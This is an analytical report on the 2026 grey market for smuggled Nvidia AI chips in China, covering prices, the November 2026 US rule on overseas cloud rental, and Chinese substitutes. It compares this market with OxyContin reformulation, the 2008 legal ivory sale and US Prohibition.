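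Nobody has published monthly sales of smuggled H200s. The closest figure is from Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*, which reports that customers rented 384 H200 servers (about 3,000 chips) in about a week in October. The report does not say how the chips entered China.

The reported H200 deliveries were probably too small to lower prices. They went to the largest internet companies, which are the least likely to buy from dealers, and none went to the smaller companies that buy from dealers.

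The hold may have contributed to the rise in prices. Traders told the Financial Times that Beijing's controls on H200 imports had made the shortage much worse, according to World Journal's *Nvidia AI晶片在中國黑市價格翻倍*, a Chinese-language summary from June 2026. This is the best evidence that the hold affected the grey market, but it does not show how much of the effect came from buyers who had been waiting for legal H200s and how much from customs keeping out smuggled ones.

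Other causes could explain the whole increase. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites market data published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which H200 rents rose 160 per cent between January and September 2026. The price of an H200 server in China rose 150 per cent between 21 January and 16 September. Rents and purchase prices need not move together, but the Chinese increase does not look unusual. The Standard reported that by April a crackdown on smuggling was also cutting grey-market supply.

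Releasing the Hong Kong stock would be a far better test. The 600,000 chips there have about as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. They would also be much cheaper than smuggled ones. By the end of October, a grey-market server cost about four times Nvidia's price for the eight chips inside it.

### What Chinese-made chips replaced

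Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips, which they could buy legally, and many did. Chinese suppliers held 41 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) takes the view that Chinese suppliers had taken over the market by the time the H200s arrived.

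Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's mostly for inference, or running trained models. Beijing claimed that Chinese processors matched the H20, and Huawei marketed its Ascend 950PR, launched in March 2026, as an inference chip. Officials told companies to use Chinese chips for inference and saved the H200 import permits for training, in effect admitting that Chinese chips were not good enough for training. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, likewise said Beijing was letting a few important developers of large models buy H200s while steering other companies to local suppliers.

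Customers paid much more to rent H200 servers than servers with Chinese chips. In September 2026 a server with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B2 chips rented for 12,000 to 17,000 yuan a month, while an H200 server rented for 128,000 in one deal, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Kunlunxin R200 Quoted at 2,650 Yuan, Domestic Inference Hits Low Price Range*. A server with eight Kunlunxin R200 chips rented for only 2,650 yuan a month, but its chips had 128 GB of memory in total, less than a single H200, so it could run only small models.

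Chinese chips did not fully replace Nvidia's for inference either. A new H20 server cost 2.4 million yuan in September 2026, about twice what industry sources had expected in July 2025. More expensive components may explain part of the difference, but buyers would not have paid so much if they had a good enough Chinese substitute. Servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, tripled in price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*. Traders told the Financial Times that customers were buying gaming processors for AI work.

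Limited domestic supply was part of the problem. In January CNAS estimated that China would make chips equal to only about 390,000 H200s in 2026, mainly because Huawei was short of advanced memory. That is more computing power than all the H20s China ever bought, but a fifth of the H200s its companies had tried to order. CNAS warned that production could be much higher if China solved the memory shortage.

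There are signs that Chinese chips could do more. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* reports that the AI company Zhipu opened a one-gigawatt data centre with clusters of 10,000 chips, none of them Nvidia's. Clusters of that size are large enough for training, although BGR does not report what Zhipu uses them for.

The largest companies also went back to weaker Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. The order was worth more than $35 billion at list prices, or nearly $12,000 per card. It suggests that companies unable to get H200s would accept a weaker legal chip in very large numbers. But they had also ordered 2 million H200s, and few of those arrived.

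## Did closing overseas cloud rental in 2026 push buyers to smuggled chips?

Chinese AI companies' best legal option was to rent Nvidia's top chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 began to end this. Days later, dealers in Shenzhen were asking 20 million yuan or more for a server with eight smuggled B300s, about five times the price a year earlier.

The rule can explain only a small part of that increase. The price had already passed 17 million yuan in early October, while renting was still lawful, and it probably rose mainly because fewer smuggled chips were getting through. Rents are better evidence that some buyers moved, because after the rule rents fell in places outside China and rose inside it. But by early December the rule had been in force for only two weeks, and operators that already served Chinese customers had until February to get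 a licence.

### What Chinese companies could rent

When a company in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chip stays there and only data moves. The Bureau of Industry and Security had therefore advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Bureau also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to cover rented computing power, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the Bureau thought it needed a new law.

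A rented B300 is the same chip that smugglers sell, so it doesn't need a lower price to make up for a weakness, as a near-threshold chip does. The cloud operator handles breakdowns, and the customer doesn't have to prepay a stranger millions of yuan. Renting also keeps Nvidia hardware off the customer's books. Many Chinese technology companies avoided owning it directly for fear of US sanctions, Reuters' sources said in April, according to The Standard.

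By late November, renting was also far cheaper than buying a smuggled server. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting. At that rate, the $3 million price of a smuggled server would pay for renting eight B300s continuously for almost six years. The late 2025 price would have paid for about 14 months.

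Some buyers would have gone to smugglers whether or not others could rent chips overseas. A military laboratory is unlikely to put its data on a foreign operator's machines, and any tenant can lose access when the rules change.

ChinaTalk estimates that about 1 million H100e of computing capacity is available to Chinese companies abroad. That is more than four times the computing power of all the H20s China bought before the April 2025 ban, and about 1.5 times Epoch AI's total for chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that Chinese-linked AI work uses 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts, or 15 to 25 per cent of live data-centre demand in Southeast Asia, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts financial commentary. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts and a B300 server about 14, so this much power could run roughly 400,000 to 1.6 million H100e, depending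 on the mix of chips. ChinaTalk's estimate falls within this wide range.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 15 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue it at all. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, sets out the main terms:

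- An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). Data centres that share their workloads count as one.
- An operator also needs a licence if it starts using chips it already has in this way.
- Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
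- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. For B300s, it is only about 200 chips, or 25 servers. Training a leading model takes thousands of B300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, so the limit rules out such training without a licence. The rule appears to apply the limit to all of an operator's Chinese customers combined, so a start-up could still rent a few servers if the others have not used up the allowance.

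A Chinese company cannot easily get around the limit by hiring someone else. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through an intermediary and requires exporters to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that operators also need a licence to train models for Chinese companies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

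The rule may still change. The Bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Chinese tenants therefore had reason to wait before replacing the computing capacity they might lose.

### What Nvidia and the data centres did

Nvidia began to limit rentals before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers. After the rule, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times, citing the New York Post.

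Operators then had chips but no customers for them. CNBC reported that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies (relayed in Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the rule had directly caused the surge in offers. Data centres in Asia were also trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers. Freedom Bunker, citing a Goldman Sachs sales note, reports that Chinese customers had cancelled or deferred capacity they had reserved overseas.

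These reports show that Chinese tenants were leaving. Displacement also requires that those tenants went on to buy smuggled chips, and the evidence for that is mostly about prices.

### What a smuggled B300 server cost

In 2026, several outlets reported the Chinese price of the same product, a server with eight B300s. The September and October prices come from *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of Shenzhen's dealers by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). Dollar figures for late 2025, September and October are conversions.

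| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | about $570,000 | Reuters, via The Standard |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | $1 million | Reuters, via The Standard |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | Financial Times, via Thubron |
| September 2026 | more than 15 million yuan | about $2.2 million | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | more than 17 million yuan | about $2.5 million | 财经杂志 |
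| 9 November 2026 | about 19 million yuan | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | 20 million yuan | about $3 million | Washington Post, via The Insider |
| Late November 2026 | about 22 million yuan | about $3 million | South China Morning Post, via Freedom Bunker |

In the United States the same server cost about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April 2026, according to Reuters. The markup in China was around 15 per cent in late 2025 and 80 per cent in April. In late November 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, put the US price at $500,000 to $600,000, while the South China Morning Post found American listings between $770,000 and $1.2 million. By then the server cost five or six times Chan's US price in China, or 2.5 to 4 times the American listings. Even 2.5 times the US price is a 150 per cent markup, far above the 50 per cent markup on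 B200 servers in July 2025.

Some of the jump between June and September may come from mixing two kinds of price. Dealers charge a spot price for a server already in Shenzhen and a forward price for one to be delivered some weeks later. Caijing's September figure of 15 million yuan is a spot price. The forward price was much closer to the June figure, at about 9.06 million yuan in early August and 10.3 million on 8 September.

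Buyers paid extra for a server they could see, because promised ones often failed to arrive. In an example one broker gave 财经杂志, a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, but by the time it lands the spot price is 13 million. The seller breaks the contract, pays a 30 per cent penalty of 2.1 million, and still ends up almost 4 million yuan better off. The broker claimed that all the servers on the spot market came from broken contracts.

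### How far to trust the listings

Every price in the table is a quote or a trader's recollection, and no record of a B300 sale at these prices has been published. Washington Post reporters who visited Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market saw gaming and workstation cards but could not confirm that the B300 servers existed, according to Dir.bg's Bulgarian summary, *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. The New York Post could not verify the listings it found on Douyin either, and people in the trade told it that many sellers were middlemen or scammers.

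Caijing's reporting suggests that a few servers can produce many listings, because several brokers may advertise the same one. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauty-salon owners had joined the trade. One broker flew to Shenzhen in August and went to a hotel where the owners of B300 servers were supposedly staying. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside, all of them brokers. He did not complete a single sale in two months. Some of the supposed buyers were also fake, including one who sent forged bank statements.

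Real machines do change hands, though. Another broker counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers in three Hong Kong warehouses in September. Freedom Bunker cites a Bloomberg report that a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips for a $14 million bank loan. The loan works out to about $194,000 per chip, or $1.6 million for eight. Because a bank lent that much against the chips, very high prices were not just dealers' talk, even if the $3 million price was.

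### Why a higher price does not prove higher demand

The price of smuggled chips can rise because more people want them or because fewer arrive. Suppose smugglers sell 1,000 servers a month at 7 million yuan each. If customs officers stop half of the servers, buyers compete for the remaining 500 and the price might reach 15 million yuan. If enforcement stays the same but companies that lost access to rented chips abroad start looking for smuggled ones, the price might also reach 15 million yuan, and smugglers might respond by bringing in 1,200 servers.

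The price is the same in both cases, but sales fall by half in the first and rise by a fifth in the second. Only the second case is displacement. If both effects occur at once, sales could rise or fall.

The timing of the price rise supports the supply explanation. Reuters' sources said the sharp increase in spring 2026 began with the March prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder, which frightened grey-market suppliers. Semafor also attributed the doubling of prices to the crackdown on smuggling. Enforcement continued through the summer, and in August prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over exports of B300 servers. Meanwhile, Chinese customs officers were stopping H200s.

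Demand was also growing for reasons unrelated to the November rule. The Chinese AI developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, each reported that usage in February and March was as much as six or seven times its December level, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Reuters. Companies that sell access to models need more chips as usage grows. Some buyers also wanted servers only to resell them. One trader forecast that the price would reach $4.5 million within two months, which gave anyone who believed the forecast a reason to buy at $3 million, according to 24h's *Chip Nvidia bị thổi giá chóng mặt*, a Vietnamese summary of the New York Post's report.

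The price rose by 18 million yuan between late 2025 and late November 2026, using the higher November figure. About 13 million of that came before 10 October, and another 2 million or so before 9 November. The three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post at the start of December said the price had held at around 22 million for the previous few weeks, so much of the remaining rise came at about the time the rule came out, or even earlier.

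Buyers may have expected the rule. Nvidia's quota was public a week before, so a tenant could have started looking for servers in October. Wu, the Huaqiangbei trader who quoted 20 million yuan, blamed recent price rises on tighter American controls, but that could mean restrictions on supply as much as the end of renting.

### How many smuggled chips were sold

Nobody has published sales figures for these weeks, which would settle the question, but dealers' accounts suggest that sales were falling. A Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock, both to buy and to rent. Other dealers quoted waits of several weeks or more. A trader told the New York Post that supplies would last two or three months, after which it would "probably be very hard to get any more into China".

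Company filings might eventually show whether purchases of smuggled servers rose after November 2026. Zhao, Wee and colleagues searched corporate filings for the New York Times and found nearly 400 servers with Nvidia chips at three Chinese companies (*Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*). Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwell chips. Many of the filings date from before December 2025, so they can't show the effect of the rental rule. But companies registered them with China's central bank, and a search of all such filings could provide a monthly count of purchases.

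Nvidia no longer says it has no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘I need to be more careful’*. He described "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its customers. His admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't show how much.

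The rule could also have increased the supply of smuggled chips. The B300s that data centres in Southeast Asia put up for sale were worth $96,000 to $150,000 each at American listing prices and about $375,000 in China. That difference is a strong incentive to smuggle them into China. Nvidia's halt on shipments and the new licence requirements for five countries would tend to reduce the supply. If sales of smuggled chips did rise in the winter, it might be because tenants had lost access to their rented chips or because those same chips had become cheap to buy.

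### What happened to rents

Rent is the price of using a chip now, so speculation and fake listings affect it less than they affect the price of a server. If Chinese companies gave up capacity abroad and tried to replace it at home, rents should fall abroad and rise in China. A cut in smuggling would also raise rents in China, but it should not lower them abroad.

The cost of renting a B300 in China rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November, while the American rate fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in the last week of November. According to Freedom Bunker, The Information reported that rates on some multi-year contracts had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. The declines seemed to be concentrated in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers had been renting.

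The evidence that rents rose in China is weaker than the evidence that they fell abroad. The 10 per cent figure comes from one reseller, who said clients were renting because they could not find or afford a server to buy. That demand would raise rents even if nobody had lost capacity overseas. 方 attributes the decline in American rents to plentiful supply there, and the broader rental indices on Bloomberg had not fallen.

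Rents can also show how much of the purchase price reflects the chip's usefulness. In April, a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan and rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that top rent, it would earn back its price in about 37 months, before running costs. At the November price of 22 million yuan, the rent would have to be about 600,000 yuan a month to do so as quickly. If the actual rent was much lower, November buyers were paying for guaranteed access over several years or hoping to resell.

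### What buyers did instead

Some buyers settled for older chips. The Shenzhen reseller who had no B300s said the H200, the H100 and even the six-year-old A100 were the best still available. Prices of less powerful hardware had been rising for months. Thubron reported that the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card whose 96 GB of memory appeals to AI start-ups, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000 in June.

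Older chips are a useful test of demand because China already had a large stock of them, which tighter border controls cannot reduce. A sudden rise in A100 prices after 19 November would suggest that former overseas cloud customers were buying whatever chips they could find. The increases reported so far mostly came before that date, and a shortage of smuggled B300s could have caused them even if overseas rental had not changed.

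The largest tenants seem to be switching to Chinese-made chips. According to 方, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving their 2027 hardware budgets to these chips. The three companies have usually avoided dealers. If they had rented most of the lost capacity, most of the displaced demand probably went to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, or remains unmet pending a licence.

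Even a small shift to smuggled chips would add noticeably to grey-market demand. If smuggled B300s replaced 5 per cent of the 1 million H100e, buyers would need about 13,000 chips in some 1,600 servers, costing about 33 billion yuan ($5 billion) at the late November price. Those chips would provide about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025.

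Few companies can pay that much. Wu, the trader, told the Washington Post that demand becomes very low beyond a certain point. He was asking 20 million yuan for a server that he said had cost about 13 million yuan ($2 million) two months earlier. As a seller, he had more reason than most to expect customers to keep paying. If he is right, tenants who lose their rented B300s in February will find few smuggled servers they can afford, and many will settle for older or Chinese-made chips.

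## What do other banned goods show about legal substitutes?

There has never been a worldwide ban on AI chips. The H20 ban lasted three months, and the rental rule was two weeks old in early December 2026, so neither can show what buyers do over several years. Economists have studied longer episodes in other markets: the painkiller OxyContin after its maker changed the pill, ivory after a large legal sale, and alcohol in the United States during Prohibition.

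When Purdue Pharma withdrew the original version of OxyContin, some users switched to heroin, and this effect grew for at least three years. A legal ivory sale may have increased poaching, but critics have serious objections to the evidence. During Prohibition, beer with almost no alcohol was still legal, but a large black market grew anyway.

### Removing a legal product: OxyContin in 2010

OxyContin is a prescription pill that releases oxycodone, an opioid, over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, without public notice, Purdue stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. The new pill cost the same and treated pain as before, but it was much less useful for snorting or injecting. Heroin was the obvious alternative. Its price per pure gram fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500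 in 2012.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been. The new OxyContin pill reached every state at once, but it should have mattered most where many people had misused the old one. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. Heroin death rates in high-misuse and low-misuse states had been almost the same and had moved together until they diverged in 2011.

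For each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse, states had a further 0.8-point fall in misuse and 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. That is about 3.1 extra deaths per 100,000 people for every point of misuse that the new pill removed. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, which suggests the cause was specific to OxyContin.

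Alpert and colleagues then used their model to estimate that heroin deaths would have risen by 21 per cent between 2010 and 2013 in a state where nobody had misused OxyContin. Deaths actually rose by 101 per cent. By this estimate, the new pill caused as much as 80 per cent of the increase. This is an extrapolation, because no such state exists.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used the timing instead. In national figures, they searched the years 2009 to 2011 for the date when each trend most likely changed. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the US Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a significant downward break in the third quarter of 2010.

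They also used each state's heroin death rate in 2008 and 2009 as a rough measure of how easy it was to buy heroin. After August 2010, combined deaths from opioids and heroin slowed where oxycodone had been common but heroin scarce, and did not slow at all where both had been common. The benefit of removing the legal product therefore depended on how easily its users could find the illegal one.

### Objections to the OxyContin studies

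A 2016 review by Compton and others argued that the new pill was not the main cause, because heroin use had started to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also find that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but this earlier rise does not explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010.

Florida is harder to account for because the authorities there began closing clinics at around the same time. The clinics had been selling huge quantities of opioids, many of them to visitors from other states. Alpert and colleagues left Florida out and got nearly the same result. Evans and colleagues found that the closures could explain at most a quarter of the rise in heroin deaths in the states that had relied on the clinics, and that the closures mattered mainly after October 2011.

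The claim that every prevented opioid death was replaced by a heroin death has weaker support. Evans and colleagues make it in their abstract, but their test only failed to rule it out. Alpert and colleagues also found no fall in total overdose deaths, but they warn that their estimates of the total are imprecise.

### What the OxyContin case implies for chips

Most OxyContin users did not switch to heroin. In a small survey of people in drug treatment, which both studies cite, a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs. Of that third, 70 per cent had chosen heroin, or about 23 per cent of those surveyed.

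Deaths could stay level anyway because heroin is more dangerous. Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at 0.15 per cent for people who use painkillers recreationally and 0.5 per cent for heroin users. If 4,000 people gave up the pill, and 3,000 of them quit drugs while 1,000 moved to heroin, expected deaths would fall only from six a year to five.

Smuggled chips can also be more powerful than the legal ones they replace. A B200 has 15 times the computing power of an H20, so a company that replaces 15 lost H20s with one smuggled B200 keeps all of its computing power. Displacement can therefore look small when measured by the number of chips, even if buyers keep all of their training capacity. Estimates of displacement under the 2025 H20 ban differ for this reason, from 6 per cent by memory bandwidth to 45 per cent by computing power.

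The effect of a chip ban would probably also build up slowly. Alpert and colleagues attribute 0.37 heroin deaths per 100,000 to the new pill in 2011, 0.94 in 2012 and 1.10 in 2013, so the effect in 2011, the first full year, was a third of the 2013 effect. Part of the delay came from old stock. The original pill still made up 7.4 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011, and Chinese companies likewise still had H20s to install when the ban began. If chip buyers adapt at a similar pace, three months of the H20 ban would have shown only a small part of the eventual displacement.

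The size of the effect does not carry over, because several things made switching more likely for drug users than for companies:

- **Addiction.** A dependent user who loses the pill needs a replacement almost at once. A company can wait for a licence, buy Chinese chips or put off training a model.
- **Supply.** Heroin sellers could meet the extra demand. Alpert and colleagues found no sign that prices moved differently in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. Smugglers can sell only the chips that somebody diverts from Nvidia's output, and the price of a smuggled B300 server rose about fivefold in a year.
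- **Buyers.** Heroin networks delivered to individuals in suburbs and small towns. Most H20s went to a few large internet companies, which usually avoid dealers.

Buying heroin is a crime in the United States, but buying a smuggled chip inside China is not, so the smaller companies that buy on the grey market have less to deter them than heroin buyers do.

### Adding legal supply: ivory in 2008

International trade in ivory has been illegal since 1989 under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a treaty that regulates trade in wildlife. Several southern African governments had stocks of ivory from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had killed to control the population. In July 2008 the treaty's governing committee let them sell some of it to China and Japan in a single sale. China bought 62 tons and Japan 45. Supporters expected the legal ivory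 to take customers away from poachers, just as the argument for near-threshold chips is that they will take customers away from smugglers.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, tested this with counts of elephant carcasses, which poachers leave behind when they take the tusks. Field staff across Africa and Asia count the carcasses and note which elephants were killed illegally. Using 562 yearly observations from 77 sites between 2003 and 2013, Hsiang and Sekar compared the illegal share of deaths at each site before 2008 with the share from 2008 onwards, allowing for existing trends.

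The illegal share jumped by about 66 per cent, and may have grown ten times as fast afterwards. Seizure records suggested that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent. Hsiang and Sekar found no matching jump in natural elephant deaths, in the poaching of other species or in Chinese purchases of gold, diamonds and jewellery.

### How legal sales could increase smuggling

Hsiang and Sekar's model has displacement in it, but it adds two effects that work against displacement. Legal sales may bring in customers who had avoided the product while it was illegal. They may also make smuggling cheaper, because smuggled goods can pass as legal ones. With the symbols simplified, their result is:

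> change in illegal sales = legal sales × (−s + a × s + m × d) ÷ (s + d)

Here *s* is how many more units smugglers offer when the price rises by one unit, and *d* is how many fewer units buyers want. The letter *a* is the number of extra illegal units buyers want for each legal unit sold, and *m* is the number of extra units smugglers can offer because the legal trade hides them.

Suppose *s* and *d* are equal. With no side effects, 100 legal units displace only 50 illegal ones, because the buyers who leave lower the black-market price, which attracts others. If *a* and *m* are both 0.3, the 100 legal units displace 20. If both are 0.6, illegal sales rise by 10.

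The model also shows why prices are poor evidence. The black-market price falls when legal goods displace illegal ones, which reduces illegal sales, but it also falls when smuggling gets easier, which increases them. This is why Hsiang and Sekar counted dead elephants instead of relying on the price of ivory.

### Objections to the ivory study

The technical advisers who oversee the treaty's poaching data disputed the study in a paper that CITES published, calling its argument "overly simplistic and logically flawed". They said Hsiang and Sekar had ruled out only a few other explanations, so a jump in 2008 did not show that the sale had caused it. The advisers concluded, as quoted in Hsiang and Sekar's reply, that the study's claims were "fundamentally flawed, both in logic and methodology" and should not inform policy on elephants.

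The most damaging objection is that Hsiang and Sekar's method gives a site with a handful of carcasses the same weight as a site with hundreds. Three economists, Quy-Toan Do, Andrei Levchenko and Lin Ma, pointed out on a World Bank blog that seven of the 77 sites held 51.5 per cent of the poached carcasses. When Fiona Underwood, one of the treaty's advisers, gave more weight to the sites with more carcasses, the 2008 jump disappeared. Poaching may have risen suddenly at many sites with few carcasses without a sudden rise in the total.

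In Save the Elephants' *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows*, a spokesman for the treaty also noted that South African rhino poaching rose from 13 animals in 2007 to nearly 1,200 a year without any legal sale of rhino horn. Growing Asian demand could have driven both rhino and elephant poaching. Hsiang and Sekar replied that they had never called the ivory sale the only cause of the increase in elephant poaching.

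The study also treats all of 2008 as after the event, although the committee approved the sale only in July of that year and the ivory did not reach Asia until March and April 2009. Any rise in 2008 must have come from the announcement, since no new legal ivory had yet arrived for smugglers to hide theirs among. Hsiang and Sekar asked for monthly data, which would have helped, but could not get it.

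The study therefore does not establish that the sale increased poaching, but it gives reason to doubt that the sale reduced it, since neither the study nor its critics found a decrease.

### What the ivory case implies for chips

Legal sales can hide smuggling of some chips but not others. Hsiang and Sekar quote a journalist's account of Chinese dealers who sold legal ivory carvings but kept the identity cards, then used the cards to pass off smuggled ivory as legal. This works because legal and smuggled ivory look alike. Paperwork for an H20 cannot cover a B200, which is a different product. But a licensed H200 and a smuggled H200 are the same chip, and a company that already owned 10,000 licensed ones could add a few hundred smuggled ones without attracting notice. Inspections, which Washington has required of some H200 buyers, would catch some of this smuggling.

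Dealers inside China can resell smuggled chips legally, so they have little need for such cover. Any hiding would have to happen earlier, at customs or in a distributor's records, where officials look for banned models.

The evidence that legal sales stimulate demand applies less well to chips. Legal ivory may have made owning ivory respectable, and Chinese state television recommended it as an investment after the sale. Chinese AI companies would have wanted Nvidia chips even without a legal H20. The nearest equivalent for chips is engineers' familiarity with Nvidia's software, which builds up slowly. When Nvidia announced the H20's return in July 2025, traders described falling demand for smuggled chips.

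The two legal supplies also differed in scale. The ivory came from a single sale of 107 tons, which the Chinese and Japanese governments released so slowly that neither had finished selling it years later. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in little over a year, far more than the number of smuggled chips. Legal chips therefore had a much better chance of displacing smuggled ones than legal ivory had of displacing poached tusks.

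### A near-total ban: US Prohibition

From January 1920 until December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. Drinking them remained legal, as The Conversation's *How Prohibition changed the way Americans drink, 100 years ago* notes, so the ban targeted suppliers, as US chip controls do. The law enforcing it defined an intoxicating drink as one with at least 0.5 per cent alcohol. Brewers could still sell "near beer" below that limit, which makes near beer the closest historical match for a chip just below the export-control threshold.

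Nobody kept records of illegal alcohol sales, so economists have had to estimate drinking from its consequences. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years. It was almost unchanged just after repeal.

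During Prohibition, some alcohol remained legal for medical and religious use, but most of what people drank in the late 1920s was illegal. If consumption is a fair guide, more than half of the old legal demand had moved to the black market within a decade, compared with at most 30 per cent at the start. Displacement measured in the first year would have been less than half of the eventual figure.

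These estimates are uncertain, and one of the economists later moved away from them. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He stresses that there are no price or quantity figures for the period, so any result depends on how well a substitute measure, such as the death rate from liver disease, tracks drinking. Liver disease takes years to develop, so its death rate is a poor guide to sudden changes in drinking.

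The size of the first fall is also in doubt. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state-level bans had little effect on deaths from cirrhosis, and that federal restrictions before 1920 may have caused part of the decline that preceded national Prohibition. By contrast, Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* describes national Prohibition as a public health measure that kept drinking per person lower long after repeal.

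### Why near beer did not keep drinkers out of the black market

None of these studies measured how much near beer people bought in place of illegal drink, so the effect of the legal drink on its own is unknown. They do show that it was not enough to prevent a large black market.

The choice formula for chips suggests that the H20 was a much better substitute for a B200 than near beer was for ordinary beer. Ordinary beer has roughly eight to ten times as much alcohol as near beer, and a drinker cannot make up the difference by drinking ten glasses. A company can match a B200 by buying more H20s, although it pays about five times as much for training. For inference the cost difference is small. The H20 was more like a legal beer of about half the usual strength. A chip too weak to do the buyer's work at any price would be closer to near beer.

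Prohibition also changed what smugglers carried. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, an advocacy paper from a libertarian think tank, reports that beer prices rose by more than 700 per cent and spirits prices by 270 per cent, so beer more than doubled in price relative to spirits. It attributes this to the cost of avoiding detection, since a truck of whiskey is no harder to hide than a truck of beer but holds far more alcohol. Miron thinks that alcohol prices may not have risen much, so the figures are doubtful, but the reasoning applies well to chips.

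A smuggled server with eight B300s takes about the same effort to hide as one with eight H20s but has 25 times the computing power, so smugglers have a strong reason to bring in the most powerful chip they can find. During the H20 ban, the B200 was the most popular product on the grey market, though this could also be because buyers preferred the better chip.

Miron offers three explanations for Prohibition's small effect on drinking. Demand for alcohol may not respond much to price, the ban may have made drinking more attractive, or prices may have stayed low, perhaps because illegal suppliers could evade the law cheaply. He finds some support in the data for the third. Evasion also seems to have been cheap for chip smugglers in 2024, when their markups were small, but probably not by late 2026.

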